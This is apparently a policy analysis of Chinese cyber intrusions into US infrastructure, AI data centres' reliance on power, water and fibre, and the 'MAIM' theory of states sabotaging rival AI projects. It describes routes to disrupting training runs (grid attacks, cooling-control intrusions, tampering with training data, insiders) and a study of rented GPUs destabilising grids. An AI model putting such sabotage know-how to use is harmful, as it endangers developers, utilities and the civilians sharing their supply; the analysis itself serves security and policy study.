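The Chinese government may want Washington to know that its hackers are inside American infrastructure, in order to deter the United States. The co-chairs of a report on Chinese hacking from the McCrary Institute, an American security institute, discuss this possibility in a podcast listed by Threat Beat. American strategists had long hoped that fear of retaliation would keep each country from attacking the other's power grid, and Rosenzweig considers whether Volt Typhoon might be China's half of that arrangement. He concedes that Chinese intentions are unclear, but thinks the scope and scale of the intrusions make planned use in a war the more likely explanation. That is a weak reason, because wider access also makes a deterrent threat more frightening.

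The hackers' secrecy is a better objection. They deleted logs and may have kept to office hours, which people who want to be noticed would not bother to do. But a threat can work if Washington knows that China has footholds without knowing where they are, so China could hide each foothold and still want the campaign known. Evidence that the hackers left clues on purpose would support this explanation, as would more private warnings like the one reported from Geneva. In their 2024 assessment, the intelligence agencies describe the strike on infrastructure as meant to deter American military action, so they don't treat deterrence and war as alternatives.

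Beijing could also use the intrusions for coercion short of war, by causing or threatening a small outage to win a concession such as a cancelled arms sale. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that China would prefer to take Taiwan without fighting, and that many countries have become more willing to use deniable sabotage that falls short of war. A disruption timed to a political dispute and accompanied by a demand would be strong evidence of coercion. There is no public record of Chinese hackers doing this to an American utility. The Geneva remarks come closest, though by the *Journal*'s account they were a warning rather than a demand.

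The intrusions could be ordinary espionage, a view that has gained ground since 2024 because of the thefts that Dragos and Lumen reported. Espionage explains the intrusions into telecoms companies and defence contractors better than those into water plants, since a spy has little use for the password to a pump. Preparation for war would be more plausible if the hackers worked for China's army than if they worked for a civilian spy agency. RUSI states that the army's cyber unit runs Volt Typhoon, but in 2024 CISA and its partners called the group only "state-sponsored". The same hackers could also be both spying and preparing for war.

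Attack code written for one victim's equipment, or a short test of such code on a live plant, would show that the hackers wanted more than information, but not which conflict they had in mind or whether they had another aim, such as AI sabotage. To tie the access to Taiwan, investigators would need something like an order or a target list from inside the Chinese government.

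## How do AI clusters depend on power, water and telecom networks?

The biggest AI clusters can draw as much electricity as a large city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of capacity for computing hardware. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI site in Memphis, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW.

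The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and another of its pages lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would put it first. The figures measure how much power a site can draw, and most sites don't always run at full capacity. A site may also divide its chips among several jobs, so an outage there could stop many projects or only part of one.

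### Electricity

Most clusters get at least some of their electricity over high-voltage transmission lines that also supply towns and factories. Large transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and the site's own equipment lowers it further before the power reaches the racks of chips. A site that uses as much power as a city often has its own substation. A failure there may affect only that site, whereas a failure on the transmission network can black out others too.

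Losing grid power doesn't necessarily stop the computers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the usual protection in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a backup generator to start. Some sites instead use a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

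New Carlisle seems to have enough backup power for the whole site. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists two sets of diesel generators of about 654 MW each, or 1,308 MW together. Epoch AI normally adds about 20% to the computing load at an Amazon site for cooling and other overheads, which would bring total demand to roughly 1,244 MW. If both figures are right, the cluster would keep running in a blackout for as long as the diesel lasted.

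Other developers have built their own power plants, often because the grid could not connect them soon enough. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts four such data centres in the United States by mid-2026, with a combined 2 gigawatts (GW). Musk's two Memphis sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, account for 1.5 GW of that. Colossus 2 gets most of its power from gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, whose capacity had reached about 1,775 MW by July, according to Scientific American. The older Colossus 1 also takes 300 MW from the Tennessee Valley Authority and the city utility, and Cleanview lists 168 large Tesla battery units on the site.

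On-site generation still supplies only a small part of the industry's power, but developers plan much more. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put on-site gas generation at data centres worldwide at 2 GW in March, with about 114 GW planned. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reports that 30% of planned data-centre capacity is due to use power plants that the developers build themselves. Many of these plants may be late or never be built. Cleanview's range for US data centres at the end of 2027 is 5 GW to 13 GW.

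Stargate's data centers differ in where they get their power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven US sites. Abilene uses both grid power and its own gas plant, two others plan to rely on on-site gas, and three plan to use the grid. The seventh will also generate power on site, but Epoch AI could not establish how.

A cluster with its own gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of a power line, and that pipeline may also supply homes and power stations. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fed a Stargate site's 2.45 GW plant, and Cleanview now expects the site to miss its 2027 start. The refused permit may have delayed the project longer than a blackout of several days would.

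### Cooling, building controls and data links

How much a cluster depends on the local water supply varies with its cooling system. Some data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, often from the same system that supplies nearby households. If the pressure fell, such a site would have to slow down or stop unless it had stored water. But at least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed loops, which recirculate the same liquid instead of evaporating it, and New Carlisle has no external cooling infrastructure. A few days without mains water should have little effect on the computers at a closed-loop site, though the water company's other customers would notice within hours. Closed loops use more energy than evaporative cooling, so they make a site more dependent on power.

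Every cooling design needs working pumps or fans. If they stop while the chips are busy, the chips can overheat within minutes, and their built-in protection slows them down or switches them off. NERC found that both the computers and the cooling equipment are sensitive to dips in voltage.

The software that runs a data centre's cooling is OT, and it normally serves only that site. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, lists cooling systems and building-management software among the possible targets of foreign governments. It cites an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised the temperature and forced shops to throw away stock. A similar attack on a data centre would probably do less lasting damage, since chips can shut themselves down before heat damages them.

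Fibre links matter most when clusters at several sites train a model together. If the links failed, the run would stall or continue with fewer chips. A training run within one site can continue for a while after the site loses its outside fibre links, because its chips exchange data over the site's own cabling. Users of a finished model hosted at that site would lose access at once unless the developer could serve them from elsewhere.

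Long-distance fibre often belongs to telecoms companies that also carry other customers' calls and internet traffic. Both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon have broken into such companies. Disrupting their networks could cut off those other customers too, some of which might be utilities. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that AI depends on power, water and telecoms, while the operators of energy, transport and communications systems increasingly depend on AI.

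### What an outage costs a training run

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, over weeks or months. The chips hold the current weights in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so developers regularly save a checkpoint to storage that survives a power cut. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and whatever else the run needs to resume. After an outage, the machines load the latest checkpoint and redo the work done since it was saved. Developers would need checkpoints even with perfectly reliable power, because in a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips some part is always failing.

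The delay from an outage is therefore the length of the outage, plus the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. Suppose a developer is 40 days into a 90-day run, on a cluster without backup power, when the electricity fails for 48 hours. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most one more hour of work. If engineers then need six hours to check and restart the machines, the total delay is up to 55 hours, or about 2.5% of the run's planned 2,160 hours. To delay the run by a month, an attacker would have to cause about 13 such outages, and the operator would be looking for the cause after the first.

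The actual loss could be larger, because power failures sometimes damage hardware. An operator that suspected sabotage might also keep the cluster off while it searched for intruders, much as Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that the hackers had never reached. The loss could be smaller if the developer had copied its checkpoint to another site and had enough free chips to resume there.

Recovery takes longer when an attack destroys equipment, especially large transformers. Manufacturers build them to order, often for one particular substation, and in the mid-2020s buyers commonly waited two years or more. Losing one need not stop a cluster for that long, because the utility may have a spare, the substation may have a second transformer that can carry part of the load, and the site may have its own generators. But an attacker who destroyed several at once could leave a grid-fed cluster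 short of power for months or years.

Switching the power off is therefore a weak way to delay an AI project. Of the possible attacks on the grid, destroying equipment that takes years to replace would cause the longest delay and look most like war. On the shared transmission network, it would cut off homes and hospitals along with the cluster. At a substation that served only the cluster, it would spare them but would still destroy industrial equipment on another country's soil. Data centres have already been hit in wartime. WilmerHale notes that drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

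### How data centres disturb the grid

The grid's stability also depends on the clusters. A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, frequency and voltage rise, and too large a rise can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for the loss of a city's worth of demand.

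At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device called a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's review doesn't give the exact location, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, places the event in the utility Dominion's area. The line automatically tried to reconnect several times, which caused six short faults in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 thousandths of a second, and the grid's protection worked correctly each time.

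Even so, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. The data centres' own controls, not a utility, had switched them to backup power. Many had a control that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connection points at 25 to 30 substations. The grid had no serious trouble, although operators had to lower the voltage.

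On 22 July 2026, the same kind of event happened on more than twice the scale. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor pulled out of its joint on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect.

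PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two steps. By Dominion's figures, this was more than a fifth of demand in its area at the time. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

A badly fitted joint caused the data centres to disconnect from the grid, so a sudden mass disconnection is not in itself evidence of an attack. Because one faulty joint can have this effect, an attacker who wanted to interrupt one site could unintentionally disrupt dozens of others and the regional grid.

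NERC has been slow to get rules in place. NERC (2026) acknowledged in April that existing planning studies had not predicted the load losses. On 4 May it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar customers. The alert sets out seven "essential actions", including better models of data centres' behaviour and devices to record it during a fault. Companies had to report on their progress but face no penalty for failing to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to load drops and power swings that develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

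Federal regulators then ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. The draft standards would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each filed proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But PJM said in August that the first standards would not require data centres to stay connected through a brief disturbance. It expected that requirement, the one most relevant to what happened in Virginia, to follow in 2027.

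### Could someone disturb the grid through a cluster's software?

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), of Zhejiang University in China, studied whether a paying customer of a data centre could destabilise the local grid without hacking anything. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, draws much more power when working hard than when nearly idle. A customer who rapidly switched many rented GPUs between these states in unison would make the site's power draw swing just as fast. The researchers measured such swings on six GPU models, at up to 6,000 times a second on one of them.

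Their most serious results come from simulations. They modelled a 1 MW local grid, roughly a thousandth the size of New Carlisle's computing capacity, in which 1,000 GPUs switched in perfect unison. When solar-type sources supplied 90% of the power, current distortion reached 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%, and the grid became unstable. In another simulation, of a Europe-wide transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2% of all demand led to about 81% of demand being cut off.

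The physical test was far smaller, using six GPUs on a laboratory circuit that drew about 8 kilowatts, roughly 40% of it from simulated solar panels. The distortion reached the circuit's connection to the simulated grid, but the computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, and the researchers did not report a blackout. They concede that synchronising large numbers of GPUs exactly is still difficult, and that batteries and filters would absorb some of the effect. The researchers have shown that software can distort the current in a small circuit, but not that it could destabilise the grid around a real AI cluster.

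If the method did work at that scale, attackers would have another reason to break into an AI cluster. An intruder who controlled the chips might want to use the cluster's power demand to attack the grid, with no interest in the AI project itself.

### Who shares the supply?

Northern Virginia is the best-documented case of data centres sharing a grid with a large population. Dominion, the utility that supplies many of Washington's Virginia suburbs, puts peak demand in its slides at about 4,248 MW for the data centres in one part of Loudoun County and 2,186 MW for a second group in Prince William County. Data centres account for 27% of the previous record demand across Dominion's area. The Pentagon, the army's Fort Belvoir and the Marine Corps base at Quantico are also in this part of the state.

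That doesn't mean a base and a data centre share a substation. Neither PJM nor Dominion mentioned any effect on a military site in July 2026, and bases often have backup generators. An intruder in the utility's central control systems could threaten both, while an intruder in a single substation might threaten only one of them. The US government can review foreign involvement in property near listed military installations, so WilmerHale advises developers to check whether a planned data centre is close enough to one for such a review.

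Northern Virginia is a weaker example of a place where the most advanced models are trained, since none of Epoch AI's three largest clusters is there. Abilene, Texas, is a better one. The Stargate site and Dyess Air Force Base are both on the edges of the city and on the same regional grid. Dyess is home to B-1 bombers, which have flown missions from Guam. If hackers were found in the networks of a utility that served both sites, they might be there because of the bombers, the AI cluster or the city's roughly 125,000 residents.

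## What would sabotaging a rival's AI project through its infrastructure require?

The case for expecting states to attack AI clusters comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called the pattern they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

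Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons fast enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals could not trust a promise that it wouldn't. The most likely route to that position is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals. A rival that believed this would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

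Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It then interferes in secret, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next, it launches cyberattacks on a data centre's chip cooling or on nearby power plants, accepting that the victim will notice. Physical strikes on data centres come after that, followed by wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to forestall advanced AI altogether, suggests that a state might escalate slowly to give the victim a chance to back down and to find out whether milder measures are enough.

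The paper describes what its authors think states have reason to do. It doesn't call on any government to attack, but it is more than a forecast. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were predicting this arrangement or recommending it. Delaney later concluded in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they were doing both, since they also want states to make the arrangement more stable.

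### Why a threat of sabotage needs access in advance

A state can credibly threaten to stop a project at short notice only if it could act that quickly. To attack OT, it needs a foothold, knowledge of the plant and a tested attack before the order comes, just as it would for a wartime target. A state that practised MAIM through cyberattacks would therefore have to preposition in peacetime, either in the networks of its rival's AI developers and data centres or in those of the utilities that supply them.

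Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this conclusion when they write that a military cyber command does not need much excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is its job even when little is at stake.

How early the state must start preparing depends on how much warning it expects. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, while MIRI cites others who think it could be over before a rival identified it and responded. At the water utility CISA described, the hackers took nine months to reach a server next to the OT, and an attack would have needed further work. A state that started preparing when the recursion began might be ready in time if the recursion lasted two years, but would be much too late if it lasted three months.

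The state might also miss the start of its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. He argues that a state with such a poor view of its rival could sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Under either view, a state that expects to learn of a project late has a strong reason to gain access to its rival's infrastructure beforehand.

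The state also would not know which developer to prepare for. The three largest clusters in Epoch AI's ranking serve different companies and are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, so a cautious planner would want access to the infrastructure around all of them.

A state could maintain standing access through short visits, as Volt Typhoon did through Silent Train, without keeping a foothold for years. It would still have to return often enough to study the equipment and keep its passwords current.

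### Routes that avoid the grid

All of this applies to cyberattacks on equipment, but a state has other ways to stop an AI project. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that an insider at an AI data centre could sabotage its software or permanently destroy its servers. A utility's defenders would see no sign of this, but the state would still have to prepare by recruiting or placing the insider beforehand. An insider could also plant a foothold for a cyberattack.

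An intruder in the developer's own network could corrupt the training data or the training run. American military lawyers have discussed this openly. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States could sabotage China's AI development in some of these ways without breaking the international ban on the use of force. MIRI doubts that such sabotage would achieve much, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Delaney suggests an easier method, in which China merely claims to have hidden malicious code in an American model. The US government might then be afraid to use the model for military work.

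A state could also cut off a rival's supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block a rival's access to the best AI hardware for months or years, and the United States already restricts chip exports to China. China's nearest equivalent would be to stop shipments from Taiwan, where Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated. A blockade of Taiwan could well start the war that US agencies think China is preparing for.

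Physical attacks don't require network access. Delaney mentions hiring local criminals to cut fibre cables or damage a data centre's grid connection, which would be far less drastic than firing missiles. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre sites, by Brookings' count. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said Iran had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations, so this was a wartime strike on a military supplier rather than an attempt to slow an AI project.

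The table compares these routes. Its entries are rough judgements, because most of these attacks have no public precedent against an AI cluster.

| Route | Preparation inside the target | Likely delay | Harm to bystanders | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on the shared grid | Foothold in a utility's OT | Hours or days for a blackout; months or years if several large transformers fail | High | Moderate, since the outage is obvious but its cause may not be |
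| Cyberattack on a data centre's own cooling or power | Foothold in the site's OT | Hours or days; longer if equipment breaks | Low | Fairly good, since it may look like a fault |
| Tampering with a training run | Foothold in the developer's network | Hours to weeks, depending on when the developer notices | Low | Good |
| Insider sabotage | A recruited employee | Hours to months | Usually low | Good until someone catches the insider |
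| Blocking chip supplies | None | Months or years | Widespread economic harm | Very poor |
| Missile or drone strike | None | Months or more at the site hit | Deaths likely among staff | Very poor |

A saboteur who cared only about the AI project would usually do better to break into the developer's network or the data centre's cooling controls than to attack the shared grid. Attacking the grid harms many bystanders, and an ordinary blackout delays training only briefly.

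The saboteur might still go through the utility if its government already had a foothold there. A state that had spent years getting into American utilities to prepare for a war could use the same access against an AI cluster with little extra work. The poor defenses of some small utilities are a weaker reason to choose this route, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax".

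### Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus

*US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reports that the United States prepared for both narrow sabotage and war against Iran during the same years.

Stuxnet was a narrow operation against the plant at Natanz where Iran used fast-spinning centrifuges to enrich uranium. Mazzetti and Sanger attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, under the code name Olympic Games. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak.

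One version of Stuxnet spent 15 minutes driving the centrifuges towards a speed at which their rotors would fly apart. It then waited about 27 days and slowed them for 50 minutes. Each time, it switched off the operators' warnings. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, so the operators could mistake the damage for bad manufacturing. According to an estimate in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013), well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack. Even so, the code spread far beyond Natanz, and researchers analysed it.

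Despite the effort behind it, Stuxnet caused only a modest delay. Iran had largely recovered by 2011, according to Albright and Stricker in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*. The Iran Times quotes a report from their institute's finding that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, and cites researchers who doubt the attack had any significant effect. Bombing had a larger effect than Stuxnet, and Albright and Faragasso judge in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the air strikes of June 2025 set Iran's nuclear programme back significantly.

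Nitro Zeus was a plan for US Cyber Command to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. Mazzetti and Sanger report that the plan would have required the National Security Agency's hackers to enter a vast number of Iranian networks and maintain access to them. The Americans placed implants that could be used to monitor Iran and, if the president ordered it, to attack. The planners warned that cutting off large parts of the grid could seriously affect civilians, and that a grid is easier to turn off than to restart. Washington shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal.

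While the Pentagon worked on Nitro Zeus, American intelligence agencies were separately designing a computer worm to destroy the control electronics at Fordo, an enrichment site inside a mountain. The president could have authorised that attack in peacetime as a covert operation.

The evidence for Nitro Zeus is weaker than that for Stuxnet. It comes from unnamed participants who spoke to the makers of the documentary *Zero Days* and to the *New York Times*, which confirmed the outline in its own interviews. The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment. Researchers had Stuxnet's code, although Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the particular equipment the code checked for.

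If the reporting is right, a government can hold wartime access to a country's infrastructure while it plans narrow sabotage of a weapons project there. But the Americans targeted the nuclear programme through equipment inside the enrichment plants, and needed access to the power grid only for the war plan. The Iranian case is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of preparation can coexist than that they would involve the same utility.

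### Would the sabotage work?

MIRI cites Stuxnet's results in its case against MAIM. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a credible threat and consequences that outweigh what the other side hopes to gain. It argues that sabotage would delay a superintelligence project without preventing it, and that a delay would matter little to a state that expects to dominate the world. AI chips are spread over several sites with different hardware and operators, who could switch the machines off as soon as they detected an attack. MIRI also reports on tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the work but never stopped it in the games MIRI describes. Such exercises reflect their designers' assumptions, and MIRI admits that the sample is limited.

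Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A developer that fears it must spend money on protection instead of research, and a state that presses on after repeated attacks has shown its rivals how determined it is. They have a point about delay, at least for a state that is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap were still that size, a six-month delay could close it.

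Delaying a rival's AI training by six months through blackouts alone would be hard. The two-day blackout in the earlier example delayed training by at most 55 hours, so China would have to cause about 80 of them. Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a six-month delay as the threshold for counting MAIM as a success, and allows for missile strikes as well as cyberattacks. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then cause a delay that long, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. That gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely.

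Mazarr, of RAND, an American research institute that often works for the military, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued earlier that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The two sides seem to be considering different aims. Crippling a whole AI industry might well require hitting hundreds of sites, but interrupting one recursion might require hitting only a few, provided that the attacker knew which ones and the developer had no spare capacity elsewhere. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would make an attack even less effective, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy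 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Fear of retaliation might also deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also think attacks involving advanced AI could be very hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage stops the project whether or not anyone knows who did it.

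That answer fits badly with the rest of their argument. They also want early, limited attacks to warn the victim that it has crossed a line. A blackout that nobody claims, and that looks like the failed joint in Virginia in July 2026, would not convey that warning. To convey it, the saboteur would have to give up some deniability and say that the attack was about AI.

### Is any state doing this?

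There is no public evidence that a state has prepositioned to sabotage an AI project. The published accounts of Volt Typhoon, QTFY and Salt Typhoon describe espionage or preparation to disrupt infrastructure, and none links a foothold to a plan against an AI cluster. In April 2025, MIRI asked why the world had not seen threats or sabotage against AI progress, beyond export controls.

Perhaps neither government yet sees AI the way the theory requires. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Mazarr reads most reports on Chinese thinking as describing a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr adds that this could change if either side saw a single threshold ahead and feared its rival would cross it first.

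Alternatively, the preparation may exist but have stayed secret. Nitro Zeus became public only after the United States had shelved it, when participants talked to journalists.

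## Could a defender tell AI sabotage from preparation for war?

A utility that finds one foothold in its network almost certainly can't tell whether it is meant for AI sabotage or for war. A government that could see every network the same hackers had entered would have a better chance, because preparing for war requires access to many places that are useless to someone who only wants to stop an AI project. But governments usually see only some of those networks, and examining one more closely helps less than one might expect.

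### Why an intrusion is so hard to read

The best-known explanation adapts the security dilemma, an older idea about armies. One state arms to protect itself, but its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it feels threatened and arms too. Buchanan (2017) argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that hacking has a similar effect. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of the book, traces the original idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Jervis called the dilemma "doubly dangerous" when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for the two apart.

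A state that wants to be able to damage a rival's network has to break in long before it attacks. But Buchanan points out that a state with no plans to attack also has a reason to break in, because it can learn what a rival's hackers intend by reading their files. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA broke into computers Chinese hackers were using and found data on their past victims and future targets. Two states that mean each other no harm may therefore break into each other's networks. Since either could use its access to do damage, each may mistake the other's intrusion for the start of an attack.

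Self-defence is a poor explanation for a foothold in a water utility, which has no hackers for China to watch, but a better one for a foothold at an AI developer. A government that feared a rival was close to superintelligence might break in to find out, and might be reassured by what it read. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks such spying below any sabotage, but the developer could not know that the intruder meant to go no further.

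Rebecca Slayton, one of the reviewers brought together by Nye and colleagues, thinks Buchanan defined the dilemma too narrowly, because states also hack to protect their security in general. Her example is Stuxnet, which was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. AI sabotage would have a similar motive, so a state could regard it as defensive even if it damaged another country's equipment.

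When governments can't tell what a rival wants, they often plan for the worst it could do. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) explains why it is difficult to plan this way for hacking. A satellite can photograph troop movements from a distance, but to learn what a rival's hackers can do, a government has to break into their networks, which alarms the rival.

The intruder can't easily settle the matter by explaining its purpose. China would have to admit which networks its hackers were in, which would help the United States remove them. Buchanan and Cunningham argue in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that the United States would also have little reason to believe a promise not to attack, since the hackers could change their purpose afterwards. They quote a 2013 Chinese military textbook that describes the working principles of spying and attacking as "essentially identical"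 and adds that an operator can turn one into the other by pressing a key.

Another Chinese military text that they quote is slightly more useful to defenders. Its writers thought that preparing an attack takes deeper scanning of the target and far more concealment than spying does. If they were right, an unusually thorough survey of a plant's controls would be evidence against espionage, but it wouldn't help a defender tell preparation for war from AI sabotage.

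Investigators may also lack the time to work out what a piece of malware does. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that this can take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if the malware could only spy, an attacker might install something more harmful through the same hole in the network until the victim found and closed it.

### Shared systems

In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, also explains how an intruder with a limited aim can appear to have a much larger one. He uses "entanglement" to mean that nuclear and non-nuclear forces rely on the same equipment. Some American early-warning systems, for example, serve both. If an enemy attacked them to win a conventional battle, Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", and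 adds that the victim could mistake spying on such a system for an attack on it.

Acton was writing about nuclear command systems and judged other escalation risks from hacking to be less serious, so the argument doesn't apply directly to power companies. But a utility that supplies both an AI cluster and a military base has a similar problem. At Abilene, for instance, an intruder who wanted only to interrupt the Stargate cluster might enter a network that Dyess Air Force Base also relied on, and American officials would then find Chinese hackers in the power supply of a bomber base.

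The intruder might also reach the base's supply by accident. Acton notes that malware can spread from the intended network to a more sensitive one, and that attackers find this hard to predict because they rarely have a complete map of the connections. He also expects people who fear hackers to blame ordinary faults on them, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A utility investigating an outage like the one in Virginia in July 2026 would have to allow for its own operators doing this.

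Jon Lindsay, another of the reviewers in Nye and colleagues, gives a reason to think that many alarming footholds are for spying. Good access is valuable to a spy for as long as it lasts, while an attack, especially a failed one, reveals how the hackers got in, so hackers who could do either will often prefer to keep spying. This is a fair reason to take espionage seriously even where the hackers could do damage, though it applies less to a pump controller, which holds little information worth stealing.

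### What each purpose would leave behind

Investigators who found several footholds could compare them. The table lists what they might see. The entries for espionage and war draw on the Chinese campaigns already described. Those for AI sabotage are guesses based on what such an operation would need, because nobody has publicly identified one.

| Trace | Espionage | Wartime preparation | AI sabotage |
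|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of sectors | Organisations with valuable information, such as ministries, telecoms companies and defence contractors | Many sectors at once, including ports, railways, water, power and telecoms | AI developers, data centres and the few companies that supply them |
| Location | Wherever the information is | Near bases, ports and routes to the Pacific, and in towns where an outage would cause alarm | Near the largest clusters |
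| Depth into OT | Usually shallow | Deep enough to operate breakers, valves or pumps | Deep in a cluster's power or cooling; none if the target is the training software |
| Tools | Stolen passwords and ways to copy documents | Stolen passwords, with attack code arriving late if at all | Stolen passwords, perhaps with code for cooling controls or training software |
| Timing | Steady collection over years | Upkeep over years, with more activity before a crisis | Upkeep that begins once a cluster is planned, with more activity around an important training run |

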